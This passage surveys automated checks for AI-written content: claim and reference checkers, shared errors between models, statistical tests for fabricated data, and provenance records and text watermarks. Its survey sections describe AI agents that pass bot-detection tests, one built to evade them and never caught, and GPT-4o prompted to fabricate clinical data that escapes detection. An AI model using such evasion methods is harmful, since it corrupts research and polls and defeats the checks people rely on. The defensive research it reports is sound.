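This method became popular with *FActScore* (2023), in which Min, Krishna and colleagues split model-written biographies into short claims and compared them with Wikipedia. Human annotators found support for 58% of ChatGPT's claims. An automatic version estimated a model's overall score to within 2 percentage points. It may still have misjudged more than 2% of individual claims, because false claims it accepted and true claims it rejected can cancel out in an average.

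SAFE, which Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford introduced in 2024, checks claims using Google searches instead of Wikipedia. It agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. If SAFE and the annotators were both right whenever they agreed, SAFE would be right about 93% of the time, but they could have made the same mistakes.

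SourceCheckup, a medical checker that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, checks whether a cited page supports a statement. The team used it on about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, from answers to 800 questions. Its verdicts matched the consensus of a panel of doctors 88% of the time. It rated about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search as unsupported, and nearly half of that model's answers contained at least one. The unsupported statements were probably concentrated in some of the answers, because if they had been spread independently, even answers with two statements would have been fully supported only 49% of the time, and most answers are longer.

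A checker's own errors also distort the rates it reports. If a share T of claims is unsupported, the share that the checker flags is:

flagged share = T × H + (1 − T) × F

If 10% of claims should be flagged, a checker with a hit rate (H) of 88% and a false-alarm rate (F) of 12% flags 19.6% of all claims, almost twice the true rate. Researchers who know H and F can recover the true rate as (flagged share − F)/(H − F), but measuring H and F requires people to judge a sample that includes claims the checker accepted.

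The rates reported by the 2026 benchmarks are good enough to show that citations often fail to support claims, but not to rank two products a few points apart. In OpenBioRQ, the share of cited records judged not to support the claim fell by about a third when a second model judged the same citations. Hirsch and colleagues compared their judge with people on only 50 sentences, so its true rate of agreement could be from about 63% to 86%.

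Newer checkers also try to identify the type of error in a sentence. *InFi-Check* (2026) uses six types, including statements with no counterpart in the source. In a manual analysis of 2,250 model-written summaries, these types covered about 99% of the hallucinations. The models used to build InFi-Check's data had trouble distinguishing harmless simplifications from omissions that make a statement wrong. If a survey counted 14,000 vehicles a day on weekdays and the assistant writes "14,000 a day", reviewers might also disagree about whether the omission is an error. In such cases, low agreement between a checker and a reviewer may be due more to an unclear standard than to a bad checker.

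### Looking up references

A program can check whether a reference exists by extracting its title, authors, venue, year and identifier, searching one or more databases, and comparing these fields with the records it finds. Extraction alone causes many errors, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' audit. Li, Lin and Ma (2026) found in *Source or It Didn't Happen* that a rule-based program extracted the authors correctly from 85.6% of references in PDF files. Having a language model reread the text raised this to 98.2%.

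Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, tested checkers on two sets of references. The first contained 3,586 clean records from official databases and 2,500 bad references that the team had made by altering real ones. The second contained 2,889 correct and 467 bad references from actual manuscripts and scholarly records. "Bad" covers both works that don't exist and real works cited with the wrong title, authors or other details. These rates come from the study's raw counts:

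| Checker | Bad references caught, made-up set | Good references flagged, made-up set | Bad references caught, real-world set | Good references flagged, real-world set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| CiteAudit's own checker | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |

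Shi and colleagues argue that the made-up set is realistic because GPTZero caught 72% of the bad references in both sets. But they compared only the bad references. GPTZero's false-alarm rate was 17% on the made-up set and 47% on the real one, and GPT-5.2's false alarms rose from none to 1,379. A publisher that chose GPT-5.2 based on the made-up set would have had far more false alarms than expected. The altered references may resemble real errors, but the clean database records are a poor substitute for the correct references people write, with their abbreviations and missing fields.

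CiteAudit's own checker did much better, though its developers also built the benchmark. If 200 of 10,000 references were bad, the checker would catch about 190 of them at its real-world rates, but it would also wrongly flag about 505 good ones.

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools built by others on 104 references from three documents. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 problematic references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, at 20, but missed 15 problematic references. None of the five came close to the combination of rates that CiteAudit's developers report for their own system.

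### Real works that a checker cannot find

Many false alarms come from treating absence from a database as proof that a work doesn't exist. In the HALLMARK benchmark, Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 search three databases, and it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search returned nothing, although each database covers only part of the literature. Suppose each of three databases lacks 10% of real papers, with unrelated gaps. A checker that flags a reference when any database lacks it will flag 27% of real papers, while one that flags it only when all three lack it will flag 0.1%. In practice the gaps overlap, because a thesis or a local report may be missing from every database. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if every database lacks it or if its details contradict a record, and sending other doubtful cases to a person.

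Models that judge references from memory have similar trouble with recent papers. Without databases, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of the real papers in the benchmark's main set, nearly all of which were from 2021–2023, and 75.9% of real papers from 2024 and 2025. Two newer Anthropic models flagged only 7.3% and 12.0% of the recent papers. They may be less prone to flagging unfamiliar titles, or their training data may have included those papers, in which case the problem would return with next year's papers. Databases can also take time to add new work.

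Li and colleagues' checker, CiteTracer, has a third verdict for references that the evidence cannot settle, such as those with a page number that no database records or a nickname in place of an author's full name. It searches its own store of verified references first, then any link in the reference, then eight scholarly sources and finally the web, stopping once it has enough evidence that the reference is correct. On their benchmark, CiteTracer correctly classified all 271 unsettled references, while GPT-5.5, given the same three verdicts, called 174 of them fabricated or wrong. CiteTracer missed 2 of 1,156 bad references and called 34 of 1,023 good ones bad.

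Those results probably make CiteTracer look better than it is, because Li and colleagues designed the checker and the benchmark around the same categories. They also tested it on 957 references that conference organisers had already rejected as fabricated. It accepted none of them, labelling 929 as bad and 28 as unsettled. But that set contains no good references, so it can't show how many false alarms the checker would raise at a conference.

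A fixed program can also settle the easy references and pass only the doubtful ones to a language model. Kim and colleagues combined their own lookup program with Claude Sonnet 4.6 this way and caught 99.0% of bad references, while wrongly flagging 3.7% of good ones. They treat this result as an upper limit because they developed the lookup program alongside the benchmark. If 2% of references were bad, about 35% of the combined checker's flags would be correct. Among checkers that weren't developed alongside the benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest share of correct flags, about 16%, but it caught fewer than half of the bad references.

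These figures depend on details that a buyer may not notice. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate in HALLMARK by 10–37 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7's rate on the same references rose from 7.2% in May 2026 to 15.4% in September, although the model's name had not changed. The ranking also depends on whether a real paper cited with the wrong venue counts as a fabricated reference, and conferences have not agreed on this. An editor who only wants to know whether the cited work exists should not count flagging such a reference as a success.

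### Agreement among models and the look of a reference

Some methods try to identify fabricated references without looking them up. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten mostly small or mid-sized models for references in four academic fields, without web search, and collected 69,557 citations. To check whether each citation was real, he used a program that searched three databases and scored the closest record from 0 to 100. The title counted for 60% of the score and the authors and year for 20% each. A score of 80 or more was treated as a match.

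Only 16.5% of the titles that a single model named had a match, compared with 87.4% of those named by two models and 95.6% of those named by three or more. Naser calls the increase from 16.5% to 95.6% a 5.8-fold improvement in accuracy, but the 16.5% covers only titles that no other model gave. Of all 69,557 citations, 58% had a match, and the figure for individual models ranged from 43% to 89%, so someone who switched from one model's full list to references that three models agreed on would gain much less than a 5.8-fold improvement.

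The match rates also understate how many of the cited works exist. Of the citations that scored below 80, 58% scored between 65 and 79. When another model with web search looked up 75 citations in that range, it judged 71 of them to be real. Many of the supposedly fabricated references were therefore probably real works cited with a mistake in the details. With a threshold of 65, 83% of all the citations would have passed.

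Agreement between models is still a useful sign that a work exists, because models rarely invent the same title independently. However, filtering by agreement favours famous papers. The median matched work had about 360 to 1,130 citations, depending on the model, compared with a typical 50–100 in these fields. A researcher who kept only the works that three models agreed on would lose many real but less famous papers, which are often the reason for searching the literature.

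Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of a reference, with features such as title length, number of authors and year. Unmatched references tended to have fewer authors, and only 5% contained "et al.", compared with 22% of matched ones. The classifier's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.876. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen bad item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On references from models excluded from its training data, the classifier's AUC averaged 0.834 and was lowest for Kimi K2.5, at 0.672.

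AUC summarises all possible thresholds, so it doesn't tell an editor how many false alarms to expect. Under the normal-curve assumptions of signal detection theory, it converts to sensitivity as follows:

d' = √2 × z(AUC)

An AUC of 0.876 gives a d' of about 1.63. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the classifier would catch about 64% of the bad references, and if 2% of references were bad, about one flag in nine would be correct. Its performance at spotting nonexistent works is less certain, because it was trained on the same labels that put many real works in the unmatched group. Authors and years also helped determine those labels, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise careless details. It is fast and needs no database, so it could help decide which references to look up first, but it is a weak basis for accusing an author.

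### Asking the same question several times

A user with only one model can ask it the same question repeatedly and compare the answers. In Naser's data, references that a model gave in at least two of three attempts matched 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those it gave only once. Such methods are based on the intuition, described in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), that disagreement between independent samples signals unreliability.

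Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, turns this idea into a number. Software samples several answers to one question and groups those that mean the same thing, so "14,000" and "fourteen thousand" belong together. It then calculates:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

In this formula, p is the share of answers in a group, and the sum runs over all groups. The full method can also weight each answer by the probability the model gave it. Suppose a model answers the question about Merrow's traffic ten times, giving 14,000 five times, 12,000 three times and 20,000 twice. The semantic entropy is about 1.03. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A high value suggests that the model is guessing, and the user can discard the answer or look for a source.

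The method uses no outside evidence, so it can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. If the training data contained the forged survey, the model might answer 14,000 ten times out of ten. The entropy would be 0 whether the county's real count was 14,000 or 9,000. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and excluded consistent errors learned from bad data.

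Adding more models doesn't always expose a consistent error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 were wrong on 160 of them. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six others 36 of them did. The models are now old and such errors were rare, but someone who polled all 37 would have had no reason to doubt those answers.

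### Does a model checking a model repeat its mistakes?

Critics of automatic checking object that a language model will accept the same falsehoods it would have written. *Verification Mirage* (2026) provides the clearest evidence. It tested six models on questions about medical images, then had each model judge wrong answers from all six in a new conversation, without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the study found that each model's odds of accepting an error were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the error was its own. At those ratios, a model that accepted 30% of comparable errors from other models would accept about 50–79% of its own.

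Using a different model should therefore help, but it doesn't make the errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong on the first set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Pairing the two best models may therefore give less protection than it seems to.

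In another test, one model judged others by using its own answers as the answer key. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked wrong answers as right whenever they matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. At least one of the 15 models tested was right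 on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not be used to identify which one.

This evidence comes mostly from models answering questions from memory, and multiple-choice questions can lead every model to the same plausible wrong option. A claim checker given the source has an easier task, because it only has to compare two texts. Direct evidence shows that retrieval helps with checking references. In HALLMARK, access to databases cut the share of bad references that GPT-5.1 missed from 16.3% to 3.3%, though it also caused more false alarms. With Kim and colleagues' lookup program as the first stage, the choice of language model for the second stage made little difference. Three models caught between 97.4% and 99.0% of bad references, with nearly identical false-alarm rates.

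Even a second review by the same model can catch something new, though some of the extra findings may be false alarms. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, 52.2% of the findings from two reviews by one model overlapped. In the formula for two checks, the correlation r between their misses is probably well above 0 but below 1. Leaderboard scores don't show its value, so an organisation would have to give both checkers the same sample of its own known errors and count how many they both miss.

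The objection therefore applies most to a model that judges its own answers from memory, and least to an exact lookup of a title or identifier. Retrieval falls between the two because the assistant and the checker can end up relying on the same document instead of the same memory. If both retrieve the forged Merrow survey, the checker will confirm the figure whichever model it uses.

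## Statistical tests for fabricated data

A program can check a reference against a catalogue of real publications, but there is no catalogue of patients' true blood pressures to check trial data against. Detecting fabricated numbers therefore means looking for patterns that real measurement would rarely produce, and most of those patterns disappear when an author condenses the data into averages. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, notes in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020) that a trial report typically gives ten averages for the patients before treatment, while the spreadsheet behind it holds hundreds or thousands of values. Reviewers usually see only the report, and an AI assistant that summarises it has only those averages.

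### Averages that cannot occur

Some tests need only the reported averages. The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks whether an average is arithmetically possible. Suppose 25 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7. Their answers add up to a whole number, so possible averages are 1/25, or 0.04, apart. A total of 86 gives 3.44 and 87 gives 3.48. No set of 25 answers gives 3.45, so a paper that reports this average contains an error somewhere.

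For averages reported to two decimals, the test works only if each average comes from fewer than 100 answers. If the 25 people had answered three questions each and the paper averaged all 75 answers, 3.45 would be possible, because 259 divided by 75 rounds to 3.45. Invented averages can also pass by chance. About 25% of random two-decimal averages are possible with 25 answers, and about 75% are possible with 75. Six invented averages would therefore all pass about 0.02% of the time if each were based on 25 answers, but about 18% of the time if each were based on 75.

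Nick Brown and James Heathers, who devised the test, looked at 260 articles in leading psychology journals and could apply it to 71. They found at least one apparently impossible average in 36 of these, and several in 16. They then requested the data for 21 articles and received it for nine. All nine contained real reporting errors, and three needed extensive corrections. The causes included a spreadsheet formula that covered the wrong cells and sample sizes that still counted excluded participants. Brown and Heathers had also mistakenly treated a measure with several questions as a single question.

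### Baseline tables, repeated rows and digits

In a randomised trial, chance decides which treatment each patient gets, so before treatment the groups should differ in age or height only by chance. For each baseline variable, a p value gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the reported one. In honest trials, p values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A value very close to 0 means that the groups differ more than they should, and one very close to 1 means that they are suspiciously alike. Carlisle combines a trial's p values into one. The Pharmaceutical Journal reports that he earlier applied the method to 5,087 published trials and found extreme values in more than 80.

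The calculation assumes that the trial randomised each patient separately, that the averages have enough digits and that the variables are unrelated. Height and weight break the last assumption because taller groups are usually heavier. In a later set of 526 submitted trials, 25 had a combined value below 0.01, compared with about five expected. Carlisle judged that 73 of the 526 contained false data, but only about 12 of those were among the 25. The 0.01 threshold flagged about 16% of the trials he considered false and about 3% of the others.

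Searching for repeated rows requires the individual records. Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, recount how three young researchers noticed many duplicated rows in the data of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist. Investigators later found that he had fabricated data for 55 of his publications and ten students' theses. Repeats are suspicious only if chance would rarely produce them. Five yes-or-no questions allow 32 combinations of answers, so a survey of 33 people must contain a duplicate. If two patients have the same dozen laboratory results, one record is far more likely to be a copy of the other, although a clerk may have entered one patient twice.

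Digit tests also have conditions. The last digits of a measurement should be spread about evenly from 0 to 9 if the values vary widely and nobody has rounded them. Blood pressures that a nurse reads from a dial and rounds to the nearest ten will fail honestly. For first digits, Benford's law gives the expected share of values that begin with digit *a*:

share = log₁₀((a + 1)/a)

Benford's law predicts that about 30% of values in a dataset begin with 1 and about 5% with 9. According to Crone and Green, the law needs at least 250 values, ideally ranging from 1 to 100,000 and without heavy rounding, and it doesn't apply to normally distributed data. Genuine adult heights in centimetres would fail the test because nearly all of them begin with 1. Crone and Green conclude that psychological data rarely meet the conditions.

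One trial in Carlisle's set reported 32 counts of patients, such as 26 out of 100 without nausea, and every count was even. If odd and even counts were equally likely and unrelated, the chance of this would be about one in four billion. Copying the records of 50 patients to make 100 would produce this pattern, although there are other possible explanations.

### Trials with and without patient records

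The 526 trials were all those submitted to *Anaesthesia* between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle looked for copied figures or data, impossible values and wrong calculations, and he called trials "zombies" if he considered them fatally flawed by false data.

| Material available | Trials | Judged to contain false data | Judged fatally flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual patient records | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
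| Summaries only | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

The table exaggerates how much the records added, because the two groups of trials differed. At first Carlisle asked for records only when he was suspicious of a trial. From early 2019, the journal routinely requested them for trials from seven countries with many submissions. It is fairer to compare the periods before and after this change. Carlisle had records for 5% of trials before it and 65% afterwards, and the share he judged to contain false data rose from 4% to 29%. If false data were equally common in both periods and his standards stayed the same, the earlier procedure found at most about one in seven of the trials with false data.

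Carlisle examined one trial both without and with its patient records. He had edited the paper through five revisions without seeing the records, and the journal published it in March 2019. When the spreadsheet arrived, it had 536 rows and 91 columns, and sorting the patients by age, height and weight exposed blocks of copied data. Even a careful reviewer therefore can't be expected to notice fabricated data from summaries alone. Finding it can take a long time even with the records. Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on that spreadsheet, and in another trial he overlooked repeated sequences of numbers until the fourth revision. The authors then explained that a medical student had made up the data.

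These verdicts depended partly on Carlisle's own judgement, and he says the paper "records my opinion". He was more willing to condemn a trial if its authors had submitted a bad one before. He accepts that this could have magnified any bias he had against submissions from China and Egypt. The 44% is therefore one experienced editor's assessment of a selected group, not an estimate of how common fraud is.

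According to *Can I trust this paper?*, another editor, Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, asked for the raw data behind 41 manuscripts with suspiciously beautiful results. The authors withdrew 21, and he rejected another 19 because the data were insufficient or didn't match the results. He too had picked manuscripts that already looked doubtful.

### What a failed test establishes

A failed test shows that the reported numbers don't fit the account of how they were obtained. Fraud also requires intent, which is rarely clear from the numbers alone. Carlisle's "false data" included wrong calculations, and his "zombie" trials included some that he attributed to incompetence. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, a 2026 article, describes the 26% as trials with fabricated data, a more serious charge than Carlisle made.

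The best-known trial to fail the baseline test without fabricated data is PREDIMED, a large trial of the Mediterranean diet, with a p value below 10⁻²¹. The test had correctly detected faulty randomisation. Some sites had assigned whole households or clinics to one diet instead of randomising each person. After investigating, *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the paper and published a corrected analysis.

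Running many tests also produces false alarms. If someone runs 25 independent tests on an honest dataset, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 22%. Crone and Green hold that an anomaly shows only that misconduct might have occurred. The next step is to ask the author for the records and an explanation, and then perhaps to ask the author's employer to investigate, which can take years. Brown and Heathers reported ten studies by the French psychologist Nicolas Guéguen to his university. The university called for two to be retracted, and after four years a journal had retracted one.

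### Datasets from language models

In 2023, ophthalmologists used GPT-4 to fabricate a clinical dataset that supported a false conclusion, a task that used to take a forger considerable work. In a follow-up, *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies. They found signs of fabrication in 103 of 304 tests (33.9%). These signs included names that didn't match patients' sex, first visits on weekends, and almost no correlation between measurements that should have been related.

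Taloni and colleagues then wrote instructions telling the model how to avoid these mistakes and made 12 more datasets. Only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) on these found signs of fabrication, and four datasets passed as authentic. They describe this as 29.3% fewer signs of fabrication, but 29.3 is the difference in percentage points, and the number of signs fell by 86%.

A newer detector looks at the tables in finished papers. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) compared recent papers on language processing with papers that GPT-4o had written around invented results. The program uses a language model to measure separately how predictable a table's headings and labels are and how predictable its digits are. Predictable headings appeared with unpredictable digits more often in the invented tables. The program also checks for features such as numbers that are too neatly sorted.

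The program's AUC was 0.987 for papers from GPT-4o but 0.883 for papers from GPT-5.2, which it had not seen in training. On the same normal-curve assumptions as before, it would catch about 97% of the first group and 66% of the second at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Three doctoral students who judged 50 separate tables had an AUC of 0.66, so they would catch about 24% at the same false-alarm rate. The comparison favours the program because it could combine all the tables in a paper. None of the forged papers came from someone trying to evade the program, so it would probably do worse against a determined forger.

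### Survey answers without people

Researchers can also publish fabricated data without knowing it, if software fills in their online surveys. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presents a program that answers as an invented person of a given age, income and education. It stores its earlier answers and imitates mouse movements and typing errors. Survey companies use attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, to remove careless people and simple bots. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attempts at such checks. When asked to show superhuman knowledge, such as by quoting the Constitution exactly, it nearly always declined.

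Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 such answers would have been enough to change the apparent leader in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign. The number is small because the race was close. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents, so a lead of one percentage point was 16 people.

Passing the checks is easier than getting into a real survey panel. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that the program never had to build an account history or pass a company's identity checks. They also criticise Westwood for withholding his code. One of them works for Prolific, a survey company, and another used to advise it, but the objection about panels is sound. Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would need panel accounts and would have to be selected for the poll.

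In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested respondents on seven platforms for signs of AI agents. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, a step most such studies omit, and kept the five that people rarely failed and AI agents often failed. These included a check of typing rhythm and instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, while every commercial agent given simple instructions did. Across the seven platforms, the share of respondents who failed ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that recruits through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

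If the tests caught every agent and wrongly flagged 2.4% of people, agents would make up about 4% of respondents on Prolific and 40% on Mechanical Turk. Both estimates are rough, because people at home may fail by looking up or pasting answers, and agents with human help sometimes passed. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was also not statistically significant.

### Forgers who know the tests

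A forger can learn all these methods and try to evade them. Someone who invents a spreadsheet and calculates the averages from it will pass the GRIM test. Journals also routinely print summary statistics that a forger can imitate. *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* describes how GPT-4o produced data close to a real surgical dataset when given its summary statistics.

The survey experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the objection. Six agents built by experts who didn't know the tests failed every time. An agent whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them was never caught, though the designer did not try to evade one of the five tests. Zhang and colleagues doubt that such agents are common because each completed survey cost $6.23 to run and paid $1. That reasoning applies to people who answer surveys for money, but someone who wants to change a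 poll could get 52 answers for about $324, plus the cost of obtaining the accounts.

A passed test is therefore weak evidence that data are real, and it gets weaker as the test becomes better known. Failed tests remain informative. Eight of the 12 improved datasets in the ophthalmologists' study still had detectable problems, and many forgers are careless. Forgers also can't prepare for tests that don't exist yet, and those tests can later be run on datasets already published. Survey companies can vary their tests, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

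*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) argues that data can match the statistics of real measurements and still break the physical laws that govern the supposed measurements. At Merrow, a forger could invent hourly counts with a believable average and digits. But if the only road off the bridge has its own traffic counter, which the forger doesn't control, the two sets of counts must roughly agree.

Records made during the work can provide this kind of outside check. A laboratory instrument's log shows when it ran, and an investigator can compare those times with staff rotas, appointments and supply orders. Someone could forge a log, so logs are more useful when an outside party holds a copy or the instrument digitally signs them. The people checking the data also need access to the records. In 2020, every author but one withdrew support for two COVID-19 papers because they couldn't see the patient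 data, which a company called Surgisphere said were confidential.

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, makes it harder to change the sample size or the main outcome later. Carlisle used mismatches with registered plans as one reason to ask for records. Preregistration doesn't show that anyone carried out the plan, since a forger can register a trial too.

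Replication comes closest to testing whether a claim is true, because another team takes new measurements. It is expensive, and it may fail because of chance or different conditions. Even if it succeeds, the original data could still have been fabricated.

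## Technical tests of provenance: signatures, watermarks and source records

A signed instrument log is evidence that someone creates along with the data, before anyone has a reason to doubt the data. Media files and text can carry similar evidence of their origin. A program can check this evidence almost instantly, whereas people judging photos and videos by eye do little better than guessing. These tests help establish whether a source is authentic, but not whether it supports a claim or whether the claim is true.

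### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials are signed records attached to media files and documents. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Sony, Nikon, Google and OpenAI.

Suppose the county in the Merrow example had published its real traffic survey with such a record. Its software would first calculate a hash of the file, a long number that depends on every byte. If someone later changed 14,000 to 41,000, the hash would be completely different. According to ImgKey, an anonymous website about the standard, the calculation skips the part of the file that holds the record, because adding the record would otherwise change the hash.

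The software then writes statements about the file, such as which program made it and what edits followed, and includes the file's hash among them. It hashes each statement, lists these hashes and signs the list with the county's private key, a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls the complete package a manifest. A file that passes through several editing programs can collect several manifests.

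When someone opens the survey, a checker recalculates the hashes and tests the signature. If anyone has altered the file or one of the statements, the hashes no longer match. The public key comes with a certificate in which an issuer confirms who owns the key. To establish whose signature it is, the checker looks for that issuer in a list of trusted ones. A trusted time stamp shows that the county signed while its certificate was valid, so the record remains useful after the certificate expires.

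A valid record therefore shows that the holder of a particular key signed these statements and that nobody has changed the file since. The Merrow forger could copy the county's letterhead but not its signature. The record doesn't show that the statements or figures are correct. A county with faulty counting equipment would sign the wrong number, and a camera would sign a photo of a staged scene. Someone who steals a key can sign anything until the issuer cancels the certificate.

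### Why a missing record proves nothing

Most genuine files never had a source record, and many that had one lose it. Suppose 60% of AI-generated videos and 5% of genuine ones start with a record, and platforms delete 95% of the records in each group. Then 97% of the AI-generated videos and 99.75% of the genuine ones reach viewers without a record. A missing record therefore multiplies the odds that a video is AI-generated by about 0.97, which lowers a 10% probability to 9.8%.

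A missing signature is informative only if the reader knows that the supposed author signs everything and that nothing would have removed the signature before the document reached the reader. If the county signed all its surveys and the reader downloaded this one from the county's own website, an unsigned copy would be a good reason to call the county.

Platforms often delete provenance records. In 2025, The Washington Post generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that it had Content Credentials, including the phrase "Created using Generative AI". The newspaper posted the video on eight social platforms with the default settings. None kept the record or let users see it, and only YouTube displayed any indication that AI had made the video, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. A platform that deletes records by default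 will probably delete them from most uploads, although one video isn't enough to measure how often this happens.

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, ran a larger test that year. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which had promised to label such content. The platforms correctly labelled 169 posts, or 33%.

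Indicator repeated the exercise with three generators in March 2026. It reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the posts, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 out of 105. If each platform received the same number of posts, the overall rate was about 46%. A different mix of generators could explain this apparent progress, because whether a post was labelled depended on how Indicator had made the content, which device it used for the upload and where it posted.

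Companies could fix some of these failures by reading the metadata fields that other companies use for their labels. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, explains that Meta AI puts its label in an older metadata field. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of those images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. OpenAI and Google both use C2PA records, but Pinterest recognised only OpenAI's.

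A file can also lose its record before anyone uploads it. The Decoder found that Sora's download button kept the record, while saving the same video through the browser produced a copy without one. Indicator also lost labels just by saving and cropping files. People can therefore strip the evidence from a file without meaning to deceive anyone.

The number of items a platform labels is a poor measure of how reliably it labels them. *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, by the advertising-video company Billo, reports that TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated. If TikTok catches only a third of such items, as in Indicator's test, it has missed about 6 billion. That figure is only an illustration, because Indicator's test posts were not a random sample of what people upload.

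### The green-list test for text

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can remain after a platform deletes the attached record. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a well-known method for text in 2023. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Before each token, the software uses the preceding text and a secret key to put part of the model's vocabulary on a "green list". It then raises the model's scores for the green tokens, so they appear more often. A reader sees nothing unusual, but a detector with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens.

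*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) restates the test. In simpler notation, it is:

z = (g − qT) / √(Tq(1 − q))

T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green tokens, and q is the share expected to be green by chance. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count in unmarked text, so z is the surplus in standard deviations.

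Suppose a text has 200 tokens, 130 of them green, and half the vocabulary is green at each step. Chance would produce about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. The surplus is 30, so z is about 4.2. On the normal curve, about one unmarked text in 90,000 would score this high.

*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that z is an approximation and that detectors using it raise more false alarms than expected. An exact calculation for this example gives a false-alarm probability of about one in 75,000. Even that figure assumes that each token is an independent test, as *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) notes. A text that repeats one phrase can break this assumption because the same green tokens are counted repeatedly, much as copied sources can look like independent ones.

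Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. If 65% of a text's tokens are green and chance would give 50%, the z-score is 0.3 times the square root of the number of tokens. It is about 2.1 at 50 tokens and 8.5 at 800. At that rate, a detector that requires a z-score of at least 4 would need about 178 tokens, which is more than many AI answers contain.

The signal also depends on how much choice the model has. Adding 2 to the scores of green tokens multiplies their odds by about 7.4. If green and red tokens were equally likely, the chance of a green one rises from 50% to 88%. But if a red token had a 99.9% probability, the chance of a green one rises only from 0.1% to 0.7%. Names, dates and figures usually leave little choice, so the parts of an answer that most need checking contribute little to its watermark. Adding more than 2 strengthens the signal but makes the writing worse.

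### SynthID

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses tokens differently. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) divides watermarking systems into three parts. The first generates random numbers from the key and the preceding text, the second uses those numbers to select the next token, and the third later scores how closely a text follows them.

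SynthID-Text selects tokens through a kind of tournament. Suppose "busy" and "crowded" are equally likely to be the next word. The software draws two candidates with those probabilities, and the key gives each word a random score of 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher score wins, with ties settled at random. Half the time both candidates are the same word, and the winner has a 50% chance of scoring 1. When they differ, the chance is 75%. Overall, 62.5% of winners score 1, compared with 50% of words in unmarked text.

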